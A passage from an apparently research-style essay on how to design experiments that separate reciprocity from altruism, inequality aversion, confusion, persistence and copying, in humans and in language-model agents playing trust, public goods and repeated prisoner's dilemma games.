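From treatment A alone, the agent looks strongly reciprocal, since it returns 8 dollars to a sender who gave 5. But in the control it gives 6.5 dollars to a player who had done nothing, so reciprocity explains only 1.5 dollars, or 19%, of the return. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 3 dollars in both treatments, the standard error of the difference is √(9/100 + 9/100) = 0.42, which puts the estimate of 1.5 about 3.5 standard errors above zero for this prompt. But if ten rewordings of the prompt produced differences with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error across wordings would be 2/√10 = 0.63, and the same estimate would be only 2.4 standard errors above zero.

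Cox had to compare different participants in each treatment. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) instead used the same people in every treatment, but then the order of the games can affect the results. With a model that has no memory between conversations, an experimenter can run each treatment in a separate conversation, which allows a comparison within the same model without order effects.

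### Matching the control to the game

An ordinary dictator game can't replace treatment C because it gives the wrong baseline. Suppose an inequality-averse agent always equalises payoffs. In a dictator game where it has 10 dollars and its partner has nothing, it gives 5. In a trust game that has left its partner with 5 dollars and the agent with 25, it returns 10. Subtracting the first amount from the second would attribute 5 dollars to reciprocity, even though the agent has no reciprocal motive. Using percentages doesn't help, because the agent gives half of the 10 dollars but returns two-thirds of the tripled amount.

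Results from human participants are hard to interpret for the same reason. *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability* compared the share that 519 people returned in a trust game with the share they gave in an ordinary dictator game. The returned share was only 0.02 higher, a very small effect. Without matched endowments, that difference is consistent with either a good deal of reciprocity or none.

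Averaging over all the amounts sent can also mislead, because opposite reactions partly cancel. A responder who receives the tripled value of 1 dollar may resent the sender's caution and return less than in treatment C, while one who receives the tripled value of 10 may return more. To address this, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, used the strategy method to collect a response for each level of inequality that the sender's move could create. Once they took that inequality into account, the triadic design gave evidence of reciprocity. For an agent, the experimenter can write each amount into the prompt and calculate A minus C for each one.

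The prompts need to match in their wording and numbers as well as in the money. An agent that copies numbers from its prompt might return 5 dollars in treatment A only because the text contains "5". If the prompt for treatment C mentions only 25 and 15, the agent has no 5 to copy, and A minus C wrongly includes the effect of copying in its measure of reciprocity. Both prompts should also use the same neutral verb, such as "transfer", because "return" implies a debt and "give" implies a gift.

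### Famous games and generous baselines

Language models have probably read many descriptions of the trust game and very few of treatment C. A model could recognise the trust game and answer with roughly what it recalls responders returning, then treat the control as an unfamiliar problem. A minus C would then measure the difference between remembering an experiment and facing a new one. Liu and colleagues filled their benchmark with classic studies because the human results are well established, but models are also most likely to have read about famous studies.

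Disguising the game reduces this risk. An experimenter can replace the dollars with hours of computing time, change the multiplier from 3 to 2.5, and use the same new story in both treatments. If the difference between A and C shrinks once the game is hard to recognise, recall probably caused part of it. As a rough check on whether the disguise worked, the experimenter can ask the model in a separate conversation which experiment the prompt resembles.

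A generous baseline is harder to deal with. The version of GPT-4o that gave away exactly half its money in every dictator game would probably equalise payoffs in treatment C, returning 10 dollars when the players have 5 and 25. If it regards an equal split as the most anyone could ask, it will also return 10 in treatment A. A minus C is then zero, either because the agent has no reciprocity or because its reciprocity can't raise the return any further. The online experiments with people may have had a milder form of the same problem.

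One remedy is to start from a position in which fairness gives the responder no reason to return money. Suppose the sender has 30 dollars and the responder has none. The sender passes on 5, the experimenter triples it, and the players now have 25 and 15. The sender is still richer, so an inequality-averse responder returns nothing, as does an altruist who cares most about the poorer player. The baseline in treatment C should therefore be close to zero, which makes any larger return in treatment A easy to detect.

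Another option is to make returning money more expensive. In the original design, the other player receives a dollar for each dollar the responder gives up. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who is ahead gives money up at this rate only if β, the weight on guilt, is above 0.5. If the other player receives only 25 cents per dollar, the threshold rises to 0.8. Lu and colleagues estimated β for GPT-4o at 0.61, so an agent with that value and no noise in its choices would equalise payoffs at the original price and give nothing at the higher one. The higher price has to apply in both treatments, and it also discourages reciprocity, so a weakly reciprocal agent may return nothing in either. Testing several prices would show whether the agent still repays trust at some prices where it no longer gives to a partner who did nothing.

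## Random and computer partners: separating reciprocity from confusion and suggestion

The question "How much will you give if the others give 12?" in a contribution table suggests the answer 12. People who misunderstand the payoffs may assume that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give, because they see no other reason for the question, and even people who understand the payoffs may take it as a hint to match the others. In both cases they will enter larger contributions when the others give more, and will be classified as conditional cooperators even if they don't care about the group.

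To test for this, experimenters replace the partners with computers that contribute random amounts. Nobody receives the computers' earnings, so a contribution still costs the participant money but helps no one else. The participant has no kindness or unkindness to respond to, and no other person's earnings to compare with their own. People who understand this should write zero in every row, whether they care about money, fairness or returning favours. A rising schedule must then come from confusion, suggestion or habit.

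### The same table with people and with computers

Two early studies, with 40 and 72 participants, found about as many conditional cooperators among people playing with computers as other studies had found among people playing with people. One of them, *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), also found that people who misunderstood the game cooperated more, and that standard control questions did not guarantee understanding. But participants in both studies filled in the table of contributions only for computer partners, so neither study could compare how the same person responded to computers and to people.

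Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, made that comparison with 845 people in Lausanne. Each filled in the table once for three human partners and once for three computers, with real money at stake both times. Participants read in the instructions that the computers would choose at random. Before the computer version, they had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with the computer only.

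| | Human partners | Computer partners |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution (out of 20) | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Average correlation with the partners' contributions | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Contributions to computers were 89% as large as contributions to people. Of the 638 participants who cooperated conditionally with people, 550 did so with computers too. Only 61, or 7% of the whole sample, cooperated conditionally with people and gave the computers nothing.

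The numbers already in the table also affected how much people gave. For some participants, the experimenters filled in every box in advance, and anyone could overwrite the numbers for free. When the boxes contained zeros, 30% of people gave the computers nothing, compared with only one person in 64 when the boxes contained 20s.

The 7% is a strict count, because giving a computer even one token in any row excludes someone. A person who matched people exactly and gave computers half as much would fail the test, even though half of what they gave people depended on their partners being human. Averages avoid this problem, but they differ by only 0.8 tokens. We can't attribute all of that difference to reciprocity, because replacing people with computers also removes altruism and fairness as motives.

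### Removing one motive at a time

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, separated these motives by changing where the number in the table came from. Their 191 participants in Prague each had 10 tokens and filled in four tables, in varying order. In all four, the partners were people who earned money from the participant's contributions.

| Number shown in the table | Slope | Conditional cooperators |
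|---|---|---|
| Average of what the partners chose to contribute | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Average of three outsiders' choices, imposed on the partners | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Average of random contributions, imposed on the partners | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| Average of random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | 0.322 | 40.8% |

Each row removes one explanation. In the second row, the partners didn't choose their contributions, so there is no kindness to repay. In the third, no person chose the number, so there is nobody to conform to. In the fourth, the number carries no information about the partners' payoffs, so inequality aversion gives no reason to follow it. That leaves confusion or anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an answer.

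By this estimate, confusion and anchoring account for about two-thirds of the slope, inequality aversion for a quarter, conformity for a tenth and reciprocity for almost nothing. Participants may have stopped noticing how the four similar tables differed, so Katuščák and Miklánek also tested two new groups of 60, giving each group only one of the tables, with clearer instructions and a quiz. The slope was 0.475 for the partners' real contributions and 0.282 for the irrelevant number. Among people who answered every quiz question about the table correctly, the slopes were 0.542 and 0.243, so the irrelevant number still produced a slope 45% as large.

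The calculation assumes that the motives add up. It also counts as conformity any wish to repay people in general rather than one's own partners. The public goods game may also be poorly suited to measuring reciprocity, because a contribution benefits every member of the group, including those who gave nothing. In a trust game, by contrast, the responder can reward the specific person who was kind.

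### The dispute over confusion

Other researchers doubt that confusion matters so much. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants more training and found that they contributed significantly more with people than with computers. The mix of cooperator types also differed between the two settings. At most 4% of participants misunderstood the game on the team's own test, which asked what contribution would earn a player the most if the others gave 30 in total.

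A published reply, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), pointed to a second question in the same data. That question asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but 74% of participants in the second experiment got this wrong, even after passing the training quiz. Some may have thought their own contribution could influence the others within the same round. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) added that the trained participants still gave substantial amounts to computers, and that the study had no comparison group with ordinary training.

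In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told about half of their 93 students that contributing nothing maximises a player's own income whatever the others do, and that full contributions by everyone maximise the group's income. Of these students, 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of those who read the standard instructions. This is good evidence that most rising schedules don't come from ignorance of the selfish choice, although the sample was too small to detect modest effects. The study is less informative about suggestion, because both groups filled in the same leading table.

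Studies of repeated games disagree in a similar way. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) found that contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, as we would expect if confused players were learning to keep their money. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) concluded that simple learning cannot produce the pattern of decline usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

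The best evidence against confusion comes from the modified games of Fallucchi and colleagues, in which strong conditional cooperators matched others' contributions only when matching helped the group. In the clearest case, the most profitable contribution falls from 9 tokens to 4 as the others give more. The typical strong conditional cooperator's schedule first falls with it, then rises with the others' contributions. A vague belief that higher contributions call for higher contributions can't explain the initial fall.

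However, only 27% of the 148 participants were strong conditional cooperators, and the schedules of the weak ones were much more scattered. The screen also labelled each token with what it would earn and for whom, which may have prevented confusion that ordinary instructions don't. The experiment therefore shows that some people cooperate conditionally while understanding the payoffs, but it doesn't show that this is true of most people who write a rising schedule.

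People may also carry social habits over to computers. Someone who has learned to match what others give may do so without considering who the others are, and Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that social norms explain most contributions to computers. Burton-Chellew and colleagues answer that if people misapply habits to computers, they may equally misapply them to anonymous strangers in a laboratory, so results with human partners wouldn't reveal preferences either. That seems right about motives, though a habit can still predict behaviour. However, an agent that matches out of habit will also match a script that posts random numbers.

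### What changes when a language model's partner has a different label

An experimenter can change how a language model's partner is described by changing a few words in the prompt. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, did this in a 20-round public goods game in which two players each received 10 points per round. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. The prompt told each model either that its partner was "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing against itself. It also told some models to put collective welfare first and others to maximise their own payoff, and gave the rest only the rules.

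The table shows how much the average contribution changed, in points, when the prompt gave the partner the model's own name. Each figure compares 100 games with each label, in which both players received the same type of instruction.

| Wording and instruction | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording, collective | −2.25 | −0.44 | −1.10 | −2.83 |
| First wording, rules only | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
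| First wording, selfish | 2.98 | 3.25 | 1.96 | 2.64 |
| Second wording, collective | −0.47 | −0.26 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| Second wording, rules only | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.17 | −0.40 |
| Second wording, selfish | 0.15 | 0.53 | −0.47 | −0.63 |

Under the first wording, the label made selfish models about 2 to 3 points more generous and collective ones less generous. Under the second, the effects were much smaller and sometimes reversed. Long and Teplica had also stopped asking the models for their reasoning and stopped reminding them each round who the partner was, so the wording may not be the only cause of the difference.

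These shifts are not evidence of reciprocity. In the first version, every model except Llama 4 showed gaps of 2 to 3 points in the opening round, before the partner had done anything to reciprocate. The label must have changed the model's initial generosity or its expectations. Long and Teplica did not include human or random partners.

The evidence that labels change expectations is clearer. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who expect the others to reason further ahead should pick lower numbers, down to 0. Each model played 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models and "AI models like you".

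In 21 of the models, the guesses depended on the opponent, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but the models may expect AI opponents to reason further than humans do. In an ordinary public goods game, a model might therefore contribute different amounts to people and to AI agents only because it expects different amounts from them. A contribution table removes that problem by specifying what the partners give, although the model may still have different beliefs about why people and AI agents give that amount.

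### A protocol for an AI agent

Teo asked models for a contribution at each of eleven amounts, but always with the same kind of partner. An experimenter could repeat that procedure under five descriptions, using a fresh conversation for each answer and keeping the rest of the prompt as similar as possible:

1. The partners are people who chose their contributions.
2. The partners are AI agents that chose their contributions.
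3. The partners are people, but a random number generator set their contributions. They keep what they earn.
4. The partners are random number generators, and nobody receives their earnings.
5. The partners are people who chose their contributions, but the prompt shows only an unrelated random number.

The third description is essential because comparing it with the first changes only whether the partners chose their contributions. Replacing people with bare number generators, as in the Lausanne experiment, removes altruism and fairness as motives along with reciprocity. A further version with outsiders' contributions, as in Prague, would separate reciprocity from conformity.

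The comparison should use slopes as well as averages. A model trained to be helpful may give more to people than to a number generator in every row, which raises its average without making it any more responsive to what the partners give. Two invented agents show how the slopes might look:

| Description | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AI agents that chose | 0.58 | 0.60 |
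| People with random contributions | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Number generators | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated number | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The agents look identical in the first row. When the partners no longer choose, Agent X's slope falls by 0.35, as expected if it is reciprocating, while Agent Y's falls by only 0.02. Agent Y mostly ignores a number labelled as irrelevant, but it matches anything labelled as a contribution, even one from a machine that gains nothing. Testing with the unrelated number alone would not have revealed this.

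Detecting small differences will take many samples. If slopes were estimated as precisely as those of Teo's largest model, the difference between two slopes would have a standard error of about 0.10 to 0.21. A standard error at the low end of that range would be small enough to detect Agent X's reciprocity, but not a difference of 0.1.

Comprehension questions belong in separate conversations, where they can't influence the contributions. They should cover which contribution earns the agent the most, whether that amount depends on what the others contribute, which contribution earns the group the most, and who receives each partner's earnings. A model may answer the first two from memory, because many texts describe contributing nothing as the selfish choice. Changing the payoffs makes the model work out the answers.

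Fallucchi and colleagues' game with a selfish choice of 7 tokens out of 20 does this, and it also makes some matching destructive:

payoff = 1.18 × tokens kept − 0.03 × (tokens kept)² + 0.4 × total contributions

If the others give 3 each, an agent that matches them instead of giving 7 loses 0.48 and reduces each partner's payoff by 1.60. Lowering the return in the ordinary game to 0.2 would be simpler but less informative. Each token given would then cost the agent 0.8 and earn the others 0.6 in total, so giving would lower the group's total payoff, but a reciprocal agent might still be willing to give.

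An agent that gives 3 in the modified game may be copying, or it may be accepting a loss to punish partners who gave little, which would be negative reciprocity. Running the game again with random contributions separates the two. A punisher should return to 7, since its partners didn't choose how much to give, while a copier will still give 3.

A finding of positive reciprocity would require a clearly steeper slope for partners who chose their contributions than for partners whose contributions were random, and the difference would have to hold across several rewordings. The agent should also answer the comprehension questions correctly and give 7 to random partners in the modified game. If it passed with people but failed with AI agents, the result would show reciprocity only towards people, and we would learn little about how the agent treats other agents.

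## Repeated play: separating reciprocity from copying the partner's last move

When two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for many rounds, each has real moves to respond to, so an experimenter doesn't need a table of hypothetical ones. But an agent's earlier moves affect both its own next move and its partner's. An agent that keeps doing what it did before can therefore appear to be responding to its partner.

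### Four probabilities

A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways. A memory-one strategy depends only on how the last round ended, so it consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) labels each probability with the player's own move first, so p_CD is the probability that a player cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected.

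| Strategy | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat own move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 and changes one that earned 0 or 1. Grim trigger never cooperates again once either player has defected, and Forgiver defects only after the partner has exploited it. The strategy in the last row repeats its own previous move regardless of what the partner did.

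### Three ways to score a response

The simplest index compares how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated with how often it cooperates after its partner defected:

P(C|C) − P(C|D)

Affonso uses this index in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The index doesn't account for the agent's own last move, so persistence can look like reciprocity.

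Suppose an agent repeats its own last move 90% of the time and ignores its partner, which plays tit-for-tat. The partner's last move is then a copy of the agent's move one round earlier. The agent's next move matches that move if the agent repeats itself twice (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or switches twice (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The agent therefore cooperates 82% of the time after the partner cooperates and 18% of the time after the partner defects. Its reciprocity score, the difference between these rates, is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, although the agent does not reciprocate. Against a partner that moves at random, the same agent would score zero.

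*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses p_CC − p_CD instead. Both terms measure what an agent does after it cooperates, so persistence cancels out and the agent in the example correctly scores zero. But the index doesn't measure what an agent does after it defects.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, by Han and colleagues, uses all four probabilities and splits them into three parts:

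reciprocity = (p_CC + p_DC − p_CD − p_DD) / 2

persistence = (p_CC + p_CD − p_DC − p_DD) / 2

matching = (p_CC + p_DD − p_CD − p_DC) / 2

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move and persistence is the effect of the agent's own. Matching is the tendency to cooperate more after rounds in which both players did the same thing. The strategies above get these scores:

| Strategy | p_CC − p_CD | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
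|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate or always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeat own move | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four quite different strategies score 1 on p_CC − p_CD because that index equals reciprocity plus matching. Han and colleagues also warn against a fourth index, the difference between p_CD and p_DC, which some researchers read as reciprocity. It equals persistence minus reciprocity, so an agent that responds to cooperation can look hostile to it if the agent is also persistent.

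### Twenty-five models by the partner's last move

Affonso tested 25 models in ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. All the models played against fixed strategies, and 16 of them, mostly cheaper ones, also played against each other and themselves. The table shows how often eight of the models cooperated, in percent.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Difference | Affonso's label |
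|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 60.0 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0 | 1.8 | 32.2 | Weak reciprocator |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 27.9 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Unconditional defector |
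| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 | Anti-reciprocator |

A strict reciprocator cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. A grudge-holder also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection. Ten models were strict reciprocators, six were moderate reciprocators, two were weak reciprocators, three were grudge-holders, three were unconditional defectors, and one was an anti-reciprocator. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, and GPT-4.1 should be a grudge-holder by the stated thresholds.

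Persistence could have raised these scores, because ten of the 13 fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma respond to the agent's own moves, as the partner in the worked example does. But persistence can't explain the whole score for Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated in the first round of every game and in only 70.8% of second rounds. An agent that mostly repeated itself would not have changed so abruptly, so the partners' first moves probably mattered. The model's figures come from only 72 games, because Affonso ran each pairing once for the most expensive models.

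Pooling ten games is also a problem because one of them is the El Farol bar game, in which players benefit from going to a bar only if few others go. A sensible player may therefore want to do the opposite of what others do, which may partly explain why Llama 3.3 70B looks anti-reciprocal.

Partners that move at random avoid the feedback in the worked example because the agent's retaliation can't change what they do next, though the agent may not know that. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) paired three older models with partners that cooperated with a set probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the partner defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated.

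### Generous and extortionate partners

Jung and colleagues also measured how an agent adapts to a partner's whole strategy. They took four partners from a 2014 experiment that Christian Hilbe and colleagues ran with people. The two generous partners always cooperate after the agent cooperates and sometimes forgive a defection. The two extortionate partners never cooperate after the agent defects and cooperate only 54% to 86% of the time after it cooperates. Their second index measures this adaptation as the agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each partner.

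| Model | p_CC − p_CD | Generous minus extortionate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B with long-horizon prompt | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with long-horizon prompt | −0.18 | −0.10 |

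Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt to their partners more than ordinary instruction-tuned models, which they describe as passively compliant. On the second index, the reasoning models average 0.29 and the instruction-tuned models average −0.03. But the comparison covers only three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned models, all small, and Olmo, a reasoning model, adapted less than Gemma, an instruction-tuned one.

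The long-horizon prompt adds one sentence, a reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. The team tried it because Qwen3, in its written reasoning, often worked out the best move for one round as if the partner's behaviour were fixed. The paper's summary table lists the result of 0.80 next to the reasoning group's average of 0.29, but only Qwen3 received the prompt, so the right comparison is with its earlier score of 0.53.

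Qwen3's response to betrayal hardly changed, but its cooperation with generous partners rose and stayed high through the game. Since the added sentence appeals only to the agent's own total score, the increase looks like instrumental reciprocity. All the prompts also told the models to maximise their total score, so the experiment is a poor test of intrinsic reciprocity.

Persistence doesn't inflate the second index, because an agent that ignores its partner will cooperate equally often with all four partners. But the index can't distinguish copying from reciprocity. The partners' published probabilities imply that an agent that opened with cooperation and then copied its partner's last move would score about 0.89, higher than any of the models.

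### Persistence in games between copies of one model

Han and colleagues had five models play ten-round games against copies of themselves, 2,000 games per model. Both players knew how long the game would last.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
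| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 |

Persistence exceeded reciprocity in all five. The misleading fourth index would give Grok a reciprocity of −0.50, even though Grok cooperated more after its partner had cooperated.

Part of the persistence may come from pooling games with different instructions. Each prompt told the agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. If one instruction made an agent always cooperate and the other made it always defect, every move in the pooled data would match the agent's previous move. Persistence would then be 1, even though the agent never responded to its own last move. This could matter a good deal for Qwen3, which cooperated far more often when told it was selfish than when told it was cooperative. Calculating the four probabilities separately for each instruction would show how much the pooling matters.

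In games between copies of the same model, reciprocity scores may count cooperation that has another cause. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that seven frontier models cooperated with partners they expected to make the same choice. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. An agent that sees its partner cooperate may therefore cooperate because it infers that they think alike, rather than to return a favour.

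Han and colleagues also labelled each game with the textbook strategy it most resembled. About 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat did not exactly match any of the four candidate strategies. Ten rounds rarely include enough of each kind of outcome to identify a player's rule, and a game in which both players keep cooperating includes only one kind.

### Writing the last round into the prompt

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided these difficulties by inventing the previous round. Their prompt describes two options, L and R, gives the payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1), states what the agent and its partner chose in the previous round, and asks for a single letter. They asked each model 50 times about each of the four possible combinations of previous choices, and 50 times about the opening move.

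The experimenter assigns both past moves, so the agent's earlier behaviour can't determine which situations it meets. Every situation, including rare ones such as having just exploited a cooperator, also gets the same number of answers. The first four columns below show the models' probabilities of cooperating, and the other three show values calculated from those probabilities using Han and colleagues' formulas.

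| Model | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.16 |

Pal and colleagues report the 0.54 for GPT-5. The other three values follow from their description of its strategy as lying between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift. Claude played Forgiver exactly, and GPT-4o played grim trigger. The first four models would all score 1 on p_CC − p_CD, so that index would not distinguish them.

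Persistence doesn't exceed reciprocity in any of the five models. This needn't contradict Han and colleagues, who tested other models with personas and real histories, but it suggests that strong persistence is not a general property of language models. The two results for Llama 3.3 70B are harder to reconcile, because it was the only anti-reciprocator among Affonso's 25 models but has the highest reciprocity score of the five here.

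This method also has weaknesses. The model never made the move that the prompt attributes to it. The sampling settings made the answers nearly deterministic, so 50 repetitions provide little more information than a few would. L stood for cooperation in the main prompt, so a preference for L, or for the first option, would be counted as cooperation.

Pal and colleagues then varied the probability, stated in the prompt, that the interaction would end after each round. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as this probability rose, as players who cooperate for future gain should, but Claude kept to Forgiver even when it was 50%. When players had to give up more to cooperate, GPT-5 moved towards constant defection, while Claude stayed with Forgiver until cooperating no longer benefited the pair. Claude's insensitivity to these changes is consistent with intrinsic reciprocity, but also with applying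 a rule without considering the payoffs.

Adding a single sentence had large effects. All five models switched to always defecting when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, and four always cooperated when told to be a saint. The team also had the inferred strategies play each other in 15 tournaments, and Claude's came first in 12.

### Why no memory-one index can detect copying

Reciprocity and copying predict the same values for all four probabilities in the table. An agent that returns both kindness and unkindness has p_CC = 1, p_CD = 0, p_DC = 1 and p_DD = 0, and so does a program that prints the partner's last letter. Any index calculated from these probabilities must give both agents the same score, and Han and colleagues' formula gives both a perfect 1 for reciprocity. Collecting more rounds makes the estimates more precise but doesn't distinguish the two agents.

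Changing the partner's behaviour during the game doesn't separate reciprocity from copying either. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) had models play against 240 established strategies and switched some partners' strategies partway through. The models responded within a few rounds. This is good evidence that they weren't just repeating their own earlier moves, but a model that copies its partner's last move would also respond to the switch, within one round.

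Departures from tit-for-tat are more informative, since they can at least rule out pure copying. None of the five models Pal and colleagues tested was a pure copier. Claude and GPT-5 cooperated after mutual defection, when a copier would have defected, and GPT-4o kept defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. When the prompt described two past rounds instead of one, Claude defected after mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before that, whereas an agent that copied only the last move would have cooperated. But a model that isn't a pure copier may still copy some of the time, and one that keeps exploiting a cooperative partner isn't reciprocating.

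### Designs that separate copying from reciprocity

One solution is to give the players different actions, as in a trust game, where the responder can't repeat the sender's move. *CoopEval* (2026) tabulates each model's actions by its co-player's previous action in four games, including a trust game. A repeated trust game would still need the matched controls of Cox's triadic design to rule out altruism and inequality aversion.

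Changing what the labels mean takes less effort. Affonso drew the option letters at random for each game and shuffled their order each round, which prevents a preference for one letter or position from looking like cooperation. According to the supplement, cooperation could even be option J in one round and option F in the next. If so, models that only repeated letters could not have earned the high scores.

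An experimenter can go further and design a game in which copying a partner's helpful move doesn't return the help. Suppose the agent and its partner each choose A or B every round. When the partner plays A, the partner loses 1 point and the agent gains 3. When the agent plays B, the agent loses 1 point and the partner gains 3. The partner's B and the agent's A change neither score.

| Partner's last move | What it did for the agent | A copier plays | A reciprocal agent plays |
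|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gave it 3 points | A, and gives nothing | B, and gives 3 points |
| B | Gave it nothing | B, and gives 3 points | A, and gives nothing |

If helping counts as cooperation, tit-for-tat now requires the agent to play the opposite letter from its partner's last move. A pure copier has a reciprocity score of −1, and a reciprocal agent has a score of 1. The prompt should describe the moves only by their letters and payoffs, because words such as "cooperate" would again give the agent a label to copy.

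A more sophisticated copier might match the effect of the partner's move, helping whenever it received help. Accidents can distinguish this agent from one that responds to the partner's intention. In another illustration, a random device sometimes reverses the partner's choice, and the prompt reports both the choice and the result. The two agents should behave differently only when the choice and the result differ. If the partner tried to help but the device prevented it, a reciprocal agent should still help, while one that matches results should not. An agent averse to inequality would also respond to the result, so this design can't separate it from the matcher. With 100 answers after blocked help and 100 after accidental help, the difference between the two cooperation rates would have a standard error of at most 0.07.

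Changing the partner can also test whether an agent is responding to a particular individual. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 100 rounds against the same opponent with 100 rounds against changing opponents, labeling the moves blue and yellow. In the second condition, the prompt states that opponents change and omits any history with a particular opponent. To test for copying, the prompt could also report the previous opponent's move before announcing a new opponent. An agent that copies would repeat that move, while one that reciprocates only with individuals would have nothing to reciprocate. However, an agent that passes kindness on to strangers might still cooperate.

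### A known last round

A known last round separates reciprocity from self-interest, because cooperating in that round can't earn anything later. It doesn't rule out copying, since an agent that repeats its partner's previous move will also return cooperation in the last round.

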